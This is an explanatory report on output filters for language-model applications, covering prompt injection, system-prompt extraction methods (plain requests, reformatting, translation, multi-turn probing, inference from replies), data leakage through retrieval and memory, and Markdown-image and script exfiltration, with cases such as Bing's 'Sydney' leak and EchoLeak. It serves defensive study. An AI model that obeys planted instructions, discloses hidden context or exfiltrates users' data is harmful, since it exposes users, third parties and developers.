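# Output filtering of language model responses: system-prompt disclosure, data leakage, and unsafe code and links

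## What is an output filter, and what must it catch?

An output filter is code outside a large language model that inspects each response before other software acts on it, and then passes, redacts, rewrites or blocks it. Language models are built into customer-service chats, email assistants, coding tools and search pages. In most of these products, other software handles the model's response before a person does, or instead of one. For example, a browser turns it into a formatted page, a mail server sends it, or a database runs it as a query.

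Such filters exist because nobody can yet guarantee what a model will write when strangers can influence its input. This uncertainty comes from how an application assembles a request.

### How an application assembles a request

When a customer asks a shop's support assistant a question, the question is a small part of the text the model receives. The application starts with the system prompt, the developer's instructions, which users normally do not see, such as to be polite, stick to orders and returns, and never promise a refund date. It then adds descriptions of the tools the model may call, such as an order lookup. It also includes the conversation so far and, often, pages from a help centre or policy manual that a search has matched to the question. If the model calls the order lookup, the application adds the result and runs the model again on the longer text. SecureFlag's *Hidden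 Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a security-training page, uses the term "hidden context" for all the text the model receives that the developer does not mean the user to see.

Although the developer treats these as separate items with different owners, the model receives them as one sequence of tokens (word fragments). Developers mark the boundaries with tags that give each stretch of text a role, such as system, user or tool. Training teaches the model to give system text more authority than a user's message and to treat tool results as information, never as instructions.

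In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether role tags determine which role a model assigns to each token. They trained simple classifiers to detect the assigned role from the model's internal activity, using identical passages in different tags so that only the tags could make a difference. They then took a short conversation about gardening, which included the model's own reasoning, and labelled all of it as user text. The classifiers still identified the reasoning as the model's own at 85% on average, the same figure as with the correct labels, so the wording had more influence than the tag. This test used one conversation and one open model, but the classifiers' measure of role confusion also predicted failures on a larger scale. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent send data out, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers found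 the least confusion to 70% where they found the most.

Older systems had the same problem, and engineers fixed it. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, describes how callers could once control telephone switches by whistling, because control signals travelled on the same channel as the voice. A new standard in the 1980s moved the signals to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Databases have a similar fix for SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. The programmer declares in advance which part of a query is data, and the database never runs that part. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that models will get an equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token and has no inherent division between data and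 instruction for a programmer to enforce.

Prompt injection is input that exploits this gap to make a model act against its developer's intent. In direct prompt injection the user types the input, while in indirect prompt injection it is in something the model reads on the user's behalf. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's screening system to approve it. Emails, shared documents, web pages and tool results can all carry such text, and Microsoft (2025), describing its own defences, notes that a plain text file is enough. A user who tricks a chatbot can read the result on the screen, but an attacker who hides instructions in an email never sees the reply and so needs some other way to get the data out.

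### Where the filter sits and what it can do

An application can screen the input, add warnings and structure to the prompt, or inspect the response. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared defences at all three points. Its simple output filter used fixed rules, in application code separate from the model, to block any response containing a piece of the system prompt. An output filter does not have to recognise the attack, because a leaked password is the same string however the user asks for it, unless the model disguises it.

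*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a support assistant, tested for a client, that shows why a model's answers need their own inspection. The assistant refused every direct question about itself and never revealed its system prompt, but it disclosed its tool calls, the documents it had retrieved and the output of its own safety classifier. El Yadini concludes that filtering the output is the only reliable fix. The case also suggests that the filter must check for more than the system prompt, since a rule that looked only for the prompt would have missed all of these disclosures.

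A filter's next step depends on what it finds. It can redact part of the response, such as a phone number, and leave the rest. It can rewrite the response, for instance by output encoding, which replaces special characters so that a browser displays them as text instead of treating them as commands. It can discard the response and have the model generate another, which comes from the same context and needs the same inspection. Or it can block the response and show a stock apology. In each case, it can also keep a log. David C recommends considering a record of the model's full input and output, because attackers usually need several tries and the failed ones give early warning.

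All of this has to happen before the response reaches its sink, the component that receives the model's output. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, an entry in the software-security community's list of the ten main risks in language-model applications, lists command shells, browsers, databases, file paths and email templates among the places where output does damage. The 2026 edition adds terminals, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). A model's request to call a tool is also output, so a filter that inspects only the chat text misses it.

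### Four things to catch

Hidden instructions are the most familiar kind of leak. The user is the attacker, and the leak harms the company that wrote the instructions. The harm may only be embarrassment. Ofonagoro (2026), in *WhatsApp's Hidden AI Instructions Told Chatbot Not to Mention Privacy Complaints*, reported on one set of instructions that its developer was unlikely to have wanted to publish. A leak may also help an attacker plan a further attack. SecureFlag describes a support bot whose hidden context specifies which customer tier gets premium handling, so an attacker who extracts it can pose as a member of that tier. An attacker can also use a list of the bot's tools to choose targets, even if the list contains no passwords.

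Confidential data covers passwords, access keys, personal details, other customers' records and internal documents. It overlaps with hidden instructions when developers store credentials in the system prompt, which OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises against. But much of this data enters the request through a search or lookup, and the person harmed is often not part of the conversation, such as a customer whose address appears in someone else's chat. The user may have tried to extract the address, but this can also happen without an attacker, when an honest user asks an ordinary question and the application retrieves too much data.

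With dangerous links and images, the user is the victim, and the attacker is whoever wrote the web page or email that the model has just read. The attacker plants instructions in that text that make the model collect private data and put it in the web address of an image. When the user's browser tries to display the image, it requests that address from the attacker's server, which sends the attacker the data without a click. Simon Willison, a developer who collects such cases, calls this Markdown exfiltration, after the formatting language in which models usually write links and images. Microsoft explains that a link works the same way, except that the victim has to click it. EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft's own office assistant, began with an email and ended with an automatically fetched image. The product already redacted links, according to *EchoLeak* (2025), but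 the researchers found a form of link that the redaction missed.

The last thing a filter must catch is content that the receiving system will execute, such as script in a web page, a command in a shell, or a query in a database. Who is harmed depends on where the output ends up, and companies can misjudge this. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a business bank whose chatbot put model-written markup directly into the customer's logged-in page. The bank first classed the flaw as one that users could exploit only against themselves. The testers then explained that the hostile text could arrive in an invoice or in the reference line of a one-cent transfer, and would run when the customer asked about recent transactions. In their demonstration of the transfer route, the customer's question repeated some of the instructions, so that version still needed some help from the customer.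 The bank fixed the flaw within hours of acknowledging the report, and the chatbot's answers now all appear to go through output encoding.

Researchers got Lenovo's support chatbot to produce markup that sent session cookies, the tokens that keep a person logged in, to an outside server. BetaNews' *Lenovo's Lena AI chatbot had weakness that let attackers hijack sessions* reports that a Lenovo support agent who took over the conversation would have loaded the same markup and sent their own cookies to that server. Lenovo has since patched the flaw, according to OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025).

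A chatbot that can send email can harm someone who has never opened the chat. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, reports that the researcher Inti De Ceukelaire found support bots that would email a transcript of the conversation to an address the user supplied. De Ceukelaire could make some of them write what amounted to a phishing message and send it to a third person from the company's trusted mailbox.

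### One bad reply and four checks

An invented case shows why a single check is not enough. Maya's lamp order is late. She asks the shop's assistant where the lamp is, and also probes for what the assistant is allowed to offer her. The application looks up her order, but the result wrongly includes a neighbour's order too, along with a delivery note that anyone with the tracking number can edit. Somebody has planted instructions in the note.

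According to the reply, the lamp left the depot on Tuesday and will arrive on Thursday. The reply then includes a sentence copied from the system prompt, which allows customers who complain twice a £25 credit that the assistant must not mention unprompted. It also contains the neighbour's name and mobile number, as a suggested drop-off point. Below that is a one-pixel-wide image stored on a server the shop does not own, with Maya's email address scrambled into the image's web address. The reply ends with a piece of script that would change the delivery address on Maya's account while she is logged in.

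The filter can find the £25 rule only by comparing the reply with the text that the application placed in the hidden context, because the sentence is ordinary English with no personal details, links or code. The filter then removes the sentence from the reply.

That comparison won't catch the neighbour's number, which came from the order lookup and isn't in the system prompt. A pattern for phone numbers will match it, but if the reply repeats Maya's own number for confirmation, the pattern will match that too, even though she is allowed to see it. To blank out only the neighbour's details, the filter must be given the user's identity and which records belong to her.

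Neither check catches the image. Its web address contains no sentence from the prompt, and the email address in it is scrambled, so it doesn't match the pattern for email addresses. The filter catches the image by checking its destination against the shop's allowlist of servers from which the chat window may load pictures. This server is not on the list, so the filter removes the image. It must do so before the reply reaches the browser, because displaying the image sends the data.

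An allowlist of destinations would not stop the script, because it contacts only the shop's own website. Output encoding would stop it by making the browser show Maya the script as text instead of running it. The shop can't encode everything, because it wants its links and product photos to work, so it has to decide which markup to keep. It also has to match the treatment to where the output goes, since encoding for a web page doesn't protect a database query. If the output is a program that the application intends to run, the filter has to judge what the code does. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that filters reduce the risk of running such code directly but can miss harm in valid code.

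### Offensive answers and wrong answers

Moderation, the screening of text for abuse, threats or sexual material, would have passed Maya's original reply because every line was polite. Eurostar's chatbot had content checks of this general sort on both questions and answers, but *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) reports that security testers got round them. The testers extracted the system prompt and found that the chat window displayed the model's markup without sanitising it, that is, without removing the dangerous parts. mldangelo objects in a commentary that the testers never reached another user's data or showed any concrete harm, which is a fair point about severity. Still, screening for offensive language would not have fixed the missing sanitising.

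The four checks also would not have told Maya whether her lamp is coming on Thursday. OWASP distinguishes improper output handling, which concerns what an application does with a response before passing it on, from overreliance, which concerns people who put too much trust in the response's accuracy. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man makes the same distinction in its advice to the public, but it also warns people against pasting a model's commands into a terminal without reading them, which happens after any filter has finished. Sometimes a false answer is itself the security problem. A coding assistant may recommend a software package that does not exist, and if an attacker has published malware under that name, a developer who trusts the answer will install it.

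## How do system prompts get out, and how much does it matter?

A system prompt can leak because its full text is part of the model's input every time the model writes a reply. The model needs that text to follow the developer's instructions, but it can also copy it. Users often need this ability, for instance when they ask a model to quote a clause from a contract, translate a letter or turn notes into a table. Copying the system prompt is the same operation, since the model receives it in the same sequence of tokens as everything else.

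Developers often respond by adding a line to the prompt that forbids disclosure. Jawad and Brunel (2025) point out in *PSM* that the model treats a request for the prompt as one more instruction to follow. The added line therefore only creates a conflict between the developer's instruction and the attacker's, and attackers have become good at getting the model to follow theirs.

### Plain requests

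The simplest way to get a system prompt is to ask for it. In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) studied two attacks on GPT-3, then the most widely deployed language model. In goal hijacking, the user's text replaces the developer's task with another, while in prompt leaking it makes the model print the developer's text. Simple handwritten inputs were enough, and they concluded that even attackers with little skill could carry out these attacks.

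A famous case followed within three months. In February 2023 Microsoft opened its Bing search chatbot to a small group of testers, and a day later Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got it to write out its instructions. They included the codename "Sydney", which the chatbot was not to disclose. Willison (2023) quotes another rule, which was to refuse requests for the rules because they were "confidential and permanent". The next day a second student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the same list by posing as an OpenAI developer. By that Friday Liu's original request had stopped working, but he got the instructions again with a different method. Microsoft then confirmed the list was genuine, according to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023).

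Von Hagen's result was useful because a model asked for its instructions can invent a plausible set, and an outsider has no original to compare it with. If two quite different requests produce the same text, the model is unlikely to have invented it.

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, tested this idea on services they set up with known prompts, so that they could check every extraction. The prompts came from three collections: 500 machine-written task instructions, 200 opening messages that people had sent to ChatGPT and then shared, and 153 role descriptions that resemble real system prompts. The attack sent each service up to 105 fixed requests. Five were handwritten, and GPT-4 paraphrased those to make the rest. A small trained model compared the replies with one another to estimate how much of the real prompt each contained, and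 the attacker took the reply with the highest estimate as the guess. Running the attack against GPT-4 cost less than a dollar per prompt.

They scored each guess in two ways. An exact match required every sentence of the prompt to appear word for word in the guess. An approximate match used the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. The guess counted as a match if that series covered at least 90% of the prompt:

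|LCS(prompt, guess)| / |prompt| ≥ 0.9

Across 11 models, the average approximate-match rate ran from 67.9% for Alpaca-7B, a small open model, to 95.2% for the largest Llama 2 chat model. The attack extracted 86.0% of GPT-4's prompts approximately and 63.3% exactly. Models with tags marking where the system prompt ended and the user's message began leaked about as readily as models without them. The attacker could usually tell when an extraction had worked. When the estimator reported high confidence, it was right more than 90% of the time on every model except Alpaca-7B, where the figure was 80%.

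These rates describe short prompts with no defences. None of the services was instructed to keep its prompt confidential, and Zhang and colleagues left out shared messages longer than 256 tokens. However, the requests were fixed in advance, so a person who adjusted each request based on the previous reply could have done better.

### Reframed tasks, translations and long conversations

Training a model to refuse mostly teaches it to recognise what a request for its instructions looks like, so attackers disguise the request. They might present it as a formatting job, such as turning existing text into a structured file. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi, 2026) argues that the model then handles the request as a routine conversion rather than a disclosure. Von Hagen also used a disguise, but by posing as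 a developer, which hid who was asking.

Attackers can also change the form of the answer, and translation is the best-documented example. Bing Chat had instructions to refuse any discussion of its rules, and Zhang and colleagues failed to extract its prompt with a request in English. They suspected that a filter was blocking word-for-word copies of the prompt. The same request worked when they had Bing Chat answer in Japanese, and they used a translation program to turn the answer back into English.

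Zhang and colleagues also extracted Claude 3 Sonnet's system prompt and compared it with a publicly posted version. The extracted text was close to the posted one but lacked three sentences and had one extra. Extractions through several languages showed the same differences, so the prompt may well have changed after someone posted it. A filter that looks for the prompt's English wording will find none of it in a Japanese reply, and Zhang and colleagues also got past their own word-matching filter by having models disguise the text.

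Some attackers extract the system prompt gradually over a conversation. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes sequences in which a user asks about the assistant's guidelines, follows up on the answer, and later asks for more precise wording. An honest customer could have sent any one of those messages, so a check that judges each message separately has little to flag. A filter that measures how much each reply overlaps with the prompt could also pass a series of fragments that together make up most of it.

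Nayan and colleagues' own detector links incoming messages in a session that resemble one another, then classifies the pattern of links. Repeated probing tends to produce a different pattern from ordinary follow-up questions. In tests that mixed attacks with harmless traffic, the detector caught between 91% and 100% of the attacks and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless messages. It depends on all the messages belonging to one session, and the researchers exclude attackers who work together across several accounts.

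### Reconstruction from ordinary replies

An attacker may be able to recover a system prompt without getting the model to disclose it. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) presents output2prompt, a system that infers a prompt from a model's ordinary replies. This is possible because replies reflect the instructions behind them. A cooking assistant, for example, talks about recipes, keeps to a certain tone and declines certain subjects, and with enough replies those habits narrow down what its instructions could be.

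To build the system, they collected 64 replies to each of a large set of known prompts. They then trained a fairly small language model, with 222 million parameters, to take the replies and write the prompt most likely to have produced them. For system prompts, they got the 64 replies by asking each simulated app four ordinary questions, mostly about what it was and what it could do. None of the questions asked for the instructions, so there would have been no reason for a check on incoming messages to block them.

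Output2prompt's main result comes from a test on hidden user prompts, not system prompts. Its rebuilt prompts scored 96.7 out of 100 for similarity of meaning to the originals, against 93.5 for an earlier method that needed the model's internal word probabilities. Output2prompt also scored above 92 on replies from models it had not trained on. However, prompts can score high on this scale without matching the original wording. Direct extraction requests averaged 85.8 in the same test without recovering a single prompt exactly, and output2prompt got the exact wording only 21% of the time on the chat model. It tends to recover the gist but not the wording, which is enough for someone who wants to copy an app. Its reconstructions of system prompts were limited to 256 tokens, which is short for a commercial product.

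*Reverse Prompt Engineering (2024)* describes a later method that needs five replies instead of 64 and no training at all.

An output filter can do very little about this kind of inference, because the replies contain no sentence from the prompt and are the answers the developer wanted the product to give. OWASP says that people who use an application for long enough will almost certainly work out many of its restrictions, even if they never see the exact wording.

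### How newer models fare

Some newer models seldom quote their prompts but still reveal their meaning. Jawad and Brunel ran several published sets of extraction requests against three OpenAI models. They scored each reply with the 90% overlap test described above and also had another language model judge whether the reply contained a paraphrase of the prompt.

With 30 application-style prompts and a set of polite, indirect requests, the overlap test never flagged GPT-5-mini's responses, but the judge found a paraphrase 54% of the time. With a broader set of 59 extraction templates, GPT-5-mini's leak rate was 2% by overlap and 42% by meaning. GPT-4.1-mini quoted its prompt much more often, with rates of 61% and 59% on the same templates. Measuring only copied text would have made GPT-5-mini appear to protect its prompt almost perfectly.

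These rates are averages over many requests, so an attacker who tries them all has a higher chance of success than any single rate. Telling GPT-5-mini not to reveal or describe its prompt lowered its rate from 54% to 40%. A longer protective passage, which Jawad and Brunel's program found by trial and error, lowered it to 13%.

*Just Ask (2026)* reports a higher figure. An automated agent that devised its own approaches succeeded against all 41 commercial models it tried. Outsiders don't know the real prompt for most commercial products, so success meant that separate extractions agreed, with a consistency score of at least 0.7. Agreement is decent evidence that an extraction is right, since the estimator that Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito built relied on it and was usually right where they could check. But extractions can agree and still be incomplete, and a score of 0.7 leaves room for missing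 or altered passages. The result is good evidence that each model's descriptions of its instructions were fairly consistent, and weaker evidence that the agent extracted the full text.

Sahu and colleagues wrote 80 system prompts for settings such as finance and healthcare, each containing something sensitive like an access key or a confidential policy. They kept the 46 that no model leaked when asked directly. Then they asked for the same text in a range of formats, after checking that each model could produce the format. A judge model counted a reply as a leak if it gave away any part of the instructions, even in paraphrase.

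They also tested a defence they call hardening. Before deployment, a reasoning model rewrote each prompt to spell out the confidentiality rule. The new version banned partial disclosure, told the model to refuse requests to transform the protected text, and gave the confidentiality rule priority over user requests. The table shows the share of prompts that leaked before and after hardening in two of the formats, a common configuration-file format and Base64, which turns text into an unreadable string of letters, digits and symbols.

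| Model | Configuration file, before | Configuration file, after | Base64, before | Base64, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 41% | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 87% | 28% | 4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 7% | 4% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 87% | 61% | 9% | 4% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 76% | 10% | 21% | 0% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 80% | 57% | 17% | 0% |
| Granite 4.0 H-Small | 53% | 9% | 26% | 0% |

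GPT-4.1-mini had refused every direct request, but it leaked 42 of the 46 prompts when the request looked like a formatting task. Asking for Base64 was far less effective, even though Base64 hides the text more thoroughly. This fits the explanation that the model responds to how the task looks. The result is also slightly favorable for output filtering, because a prompt rewritten as a configuration file usually keeps its words and access keys readable, so a filter can still match them against the original prompt.

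Hardening helped every model in these two formats, but by very different amounts. On Llama 3 8B, three of the other disguises worked slightly more often after hardening. The rates should be read with some care because they count a leaked fragment the same as a leaked prompt, and because the model that judged the leaks also rewrote the prompts. The rates for the last three models in the table are possible only with sets of 29 to 34 prompts, not 46. All the models are smaller or older ones that answer without a separate reasoning step, the kind that Sahu and colleagues set out to study.

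System prompts may be harder to extract from products built as agents. In pilot tests reported in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that an older extraction attack did worse as prompts grew longer and more structured, and worse still when users could see only the final, post-processed output.

### A leak with no model response

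A system prompt is also stored text, and the software around the model can expose it. In Open WebUI, a web application for chatting with language models, administrators can set a system prompt for each model. When a user logged in, the server sent their browser a list of available models that included every system prompt the administrators had written. Any logged-in user could read the prompts by looking at the data their browser received.

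OSV's *Open WebUI Exposes System Prompt to Regular User* (July 2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a server that sent system prompts to regular users. It rates the flaw as medium severity, 6.5 out of 10, and lists version 0.8.9 as the fix. An output filter, a hardened prompt, or a model that refused every extraction request would not have helped, because the model never wrote anything. The fix is ordinary web security, in which the server sends users only the fields they need, such as the model's name.

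### Does a leaked prompt do harm?

The severity score for Open WebUI is based on the prompts being highly confidential. But the same entry cites OWASP's 2025 guidance on system prompt leakage, which says that a system prompt should not be considered a secret or used as a security control. According to OWASP, the real risk is in what the prompt contains and what the developer relies on it to enforce.

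One of OWASP's examples is a bank chatbot whose instructions mention a daily transaction limit of $5,000. OWASP warns that an attacker who learns the limit could get around it, but that is only possible if the chatbot enforces the limit. If the bank's payment system rejects anything larger, the attacker has only learned a number that the bank could publish in its terms and conditions. If the limit exists only in the prompt, an attacker may be able to persuade the model to ignore it without having read the prompt. Hiding the prompt makes little difference in either case, and moving the limit into the payment system fixes the problem.

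Researchers who study extraction tend to see the prompt as worth protecting in its own right, partly because it is valuable to competitors. Many products run on a model that any rival can also rent, so the prompt may be most of what sets a product apart. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito note that people buy and sell prompts on online marketplaces, and argue that someone who has the prompt can essentially replicate the product's behaviour. This argument is convincing for an app that consists of a public model and a page of instructions, but less so for one that also depends on private data, its own tools or an existing customer base. Output2prompt weakens the case for secrecy further, because it lets a rival get a usable approximation of the prompt as an ordinary customer. A filter that blocks text copied from the prompt would still make the prompt harder to copy and the copy less exact.

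The other worry is that a leaked prompt helps with a later attack. Sahu and colleagues point out that an agent's prompt sometimes contains hidden defensive instructions or secret tokens meant to detect prompt injection. These defences depend on the attacker not knowing about them. OWASP gives a scenario in which an attacker reads that a prompt forbids external links and code execution, then writes an injection to defeat those rules and run code on the system. The leaked prompt helps the attacker, but the damage comes from an application that runs the code once the injection succeeds.

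The studies by Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, Jawad and Brunel, and Sahu and colleagues measure how often extraction works. Their high success rates are weak evidence of how much harm follows, because the studies don't measure how often a leak leads to a copied product or a successful attack.

Some leaks cost money even if they don't help competitors or attackers. In the invented lamp order, a rival shop has no use for the sentence about the £25 credit and an attacker doesn't need it to break in, but the shop pays out whenever a customer who has read it decides to complain twice. That loss alone justifies a filter that removes the sentence, even if OWASP is right about security.

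### What Anthropic and xAI publish

Two large AI companies publish system prompts, which suggests that they see little danger in disclosing at least some of the text. They do not publish everything their models receive.

Anthropic's *System prompts* documentation page covers the Claude website and apps. For each current model, the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which applies only to certain conversations where the model cannot search the web. It does not publish the versions used in other conversations. The published updates also don't apply to the Claude API, which developers use to build their own products on the model.

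Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, praises Anthropic for keeping old versions of its system prompts online, so outsiders can see what has changed. Willison noticed that a long new section on song lyrics appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing the company. But Anthropic doesn't publish prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork. Willison also asked the model about a tool for ending conversations, which the published prompt no longer mentioned. The model's answer included the rules for using the tool and attributed them to one of several blocks that the application adds after the core prompt, depending on which features are switched on. In April 2026 Willison had found the descriptions of Claude's tools missing from the published text, and got them by asking the model. So some of the unpublished material isn't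 closely guarded.

xAI began publishing the prompts for its Grok chatbot after an incident in May 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. xAI's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, lists a public collection of prompts for the Grok assistant and for the account that answers questions on X. By November 2025 the company was regularly releasing the full text for its range of Grok products, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) records. The same survey found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published nothing of the kind for their frontier systems.

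A published prompt is informative only if it matches the one in use. In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic posts, which were later attributed to a line in the system prompt telling it not to be afraid of offending people. Willison could not find that line in the history of the published prompts, and urged xAI to update the collection automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt.

ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* reported warnings from some in the industry that criminals could use Claude's published prompts, though it judged that publishing them had not significantly increased the threat. Anthropic and xAI are unusual in that their most valuable asset is the model itself, so they have less to lose by publishing their prompts than a start-up that has written a clever prompt for another company's model.

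## What other confidential data can a response disclose?

A response can disclose anything the application put into the model's context, and some of what the model learned in training. To recognise a leak, a filter needs a reference to compare the response with, such as a list of secrets or a record of who owns which data. Whether it has one depends on where the leaked data came from.

OWASP calls this category sensitive information disclosure and ranks it second in both its 2025 and 2026 lists. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), practitioners' opinion of this risk closely matches the record of real incidents, but they rank prompt injection far higher than it would rank by incident count.

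### Credentials in the context

Passwords, access keys and login tokens can enter the context even if the developer keeps them out of the system prompt. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are downloadable packages of instructions and code that give an AI agent new abilities. They sampled 17,022 skills from a public marketplace and ran the suspicious ones in a sandbox with fake credentials. Each fake carried a unique marker, so they could trace any leak to the skill responsible. They confirmed leaks in 520 skills, about 3% of the sample. Of these, 83 were malicious and the rest were carelessly written.

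The most common mistake was leaving debugging code in a skill. While testing, developers often have a program print a token to check that it works. In ordinary software the token stays in the developer's terminal, but agent frameworks capture whatever a skill prints and add it to the model's context. Such output accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 faults in the careless skills. One skill for Google's office software printed the access tokens for the user's account, and anyone who could question the agent could then ask for them.

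If the agent runs on the user's own computer, showing users their own token does little harm. The danger comes from third parties who plant instructions in content the agent reads. In 237 of the careless skills, the credentials leaked mainly when the sandbox gave the skill a web page or file containing such instructions.

Credentials are the easiest confidential data for a filter to detect, because the application can search the response for the exact string. This works only for strings the application has stored, which may not include a token that a skill fetches while running.

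### Retrieved documents

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation to answer questions from a company's own documents. Software splits the documents into passages, converts each one into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and stores the vectors in an index. When a user asks a question, the software converts the question into a vector too, finds the passages with the closest vectors and adds them to the model's context.

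Nothing in this process checks whether the user may read those passages. The original file store had permissions, but the index is a copy, and it has them only if the developer carried them over. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the missing requirement as a formula. For a query q from user u, a secure search of the collection D returns

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

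Here θ is the relevance threshold, and P is the access policy. An ordinary search applies only the first condition, so it returns a confidential document whenever that document is the best match. In Arceo and Narsing's tests, several organisations shared one index, and searches without the second condition returned another organisation's data in 98% to 100% of probes. Adding the condition eliminated the leak. Because these were probes rather than ordinary customer traffic, the results don't measure how often such an index leaks in practice.

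Developers have a reason to build a single index for everyone. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) explains that separate indexes for each role store a copy of a document for every role that may read it. A common compromise is to search everything and then discard the results the user may not see. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an officer who may see claim 4471, which is in her queue, but not claim 4472. It rates discarding results after the search as insufficient on its own, because if that check fails, the restricted passage goes to the model.

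Two measurements of this compromise appear to conflict, probably because they count different things. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of 118 studies, cites a test by Namboothiri in which searching first and checking afterwards exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), the same order of steps let no forbidden item into the model's context. A passage that the index returns and the application then discards is exposed in one sense, even though it never reaches the model.

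Checking permissions inside the database avoids the question. The survey reports that one such system cut leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. That result depends on accurate permission labels, and the survey notes that some defences fail when 5% to 10% of the labels are wrong.

An output filter is poorly suited to fixing this. It can easily compare the response with the retrieved passages, but a correct answer should repeat their content. The filter can distinguish a leak from a good answer only if each passage has a label showing who may read it. An application with those labels could have used them before the search to exclude passages the user may not read.

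### Other users' records

Records can also pass from one user to another through the software that runs the model. To save work, this software stores the intermediate results of a conversation and can reload them when the user returns. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) tested whether one client of a consumer system could reload another client's saved conversation. Each client had its own access key, but the system accepted any valid key without checking that the conversation belonged to that key's holder, so the attempt succeeded in all 200 trials. In 126 of them, the model wrote out the other client's secret when it continued the conversation.

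The wrong client already had the conversation in every trial, and more questions might have drawn out the rest of the secret, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the model partly protected it.

A shared cache can leak users' confidential data even when the model writes none of it in a response. When two requests begin with the same text, some systems reuse the stored results from the first to answer the second. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes experiments in which Wu and colleagues exploited this sharing to recover large parts of other users' queries. An output filter can't catch this leak, because the attacker learns from how the system behaves.

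When a response contains another person's data, such as the neighbour's phone number in the invented lamp order, the filter needs a record of whose data it is. Checking every response against every customer's data would be slow and would give the filter access to all of that data.

### Memory from earlier sessions

Some assistants keep information about users between conversations. *PersistBench* (2026) describes the simplest design, which is also widely used. The application saves short statements about the user and puts all of them into the context of each new session. The facts are the user's own, so the risk is that one appears in the wrong setting, which *PersistBench* calls cross-domain leakage. For example, an assistant drafting a job application in March might include an illness that the user mentioned in January.

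The risk is greater when several people or agents share a memory. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* tested a shared memory that searched without checking permissions, and 82% of the 100,000 contexts it assembled contained at least one item the requester was not allowed to see. When the software checked permissions before ranking the results, none of 200,000 contexts contained such an item, and the search found permitted items at least as well. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that its own system leaked data in 43.9% of 164 searches that should have returned nothing.

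Some systems look safer than they are because they fail to recall confidential data. *MemArena* (2026) tested whether memory assistants withheld their owner's protected facts from people who should not receive them. The facts stayed out of 4,202 of 5,475 answers (77%), but this was because the assistants did not have them available, not because they applied the permission. An assistant with a better memory could therefore leak more.

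A response can also reveal a secret that nobody told the assistant. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) planted clues in separate sessions that were harmless individually but revealed something private together. With all six memory systems tested, the model sometimes put the clues together and stated the secret. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) found the same problem with information gathered from different tools. Four models, tested on 1,000 cases, stated a sensitive conclusion in 89.4% of their answers. A filter that compares the response's text with stored records can't catch this, because no record contains the conclusion.

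### Text memorised in training

A model can also output text that is not in its context, because training stores some passages in its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) well enough for the model to reproduce them.

In an early demonstration on a commercial product, Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped repeating the word and began to produce unrelated passages of training text. To rule out coincidence, they counted only runs of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched text in a large collection of the kind used in training. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe that work in *Extracting books from production language models* and recover long parts of books.

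The researchers tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. If the reply matched enough of the book's next words, they kept asking for more until the model refused or reached the end, or until they had made a set number of requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the request until one worked.

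They measured success as the share of the book that came back nearly word for word:

recall = m / |B|

Here |B| is the number of words in the book, and m is the number of matching words in passages at least 100 words long. Shorter matches did not count because they could occur by chance. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter novel.

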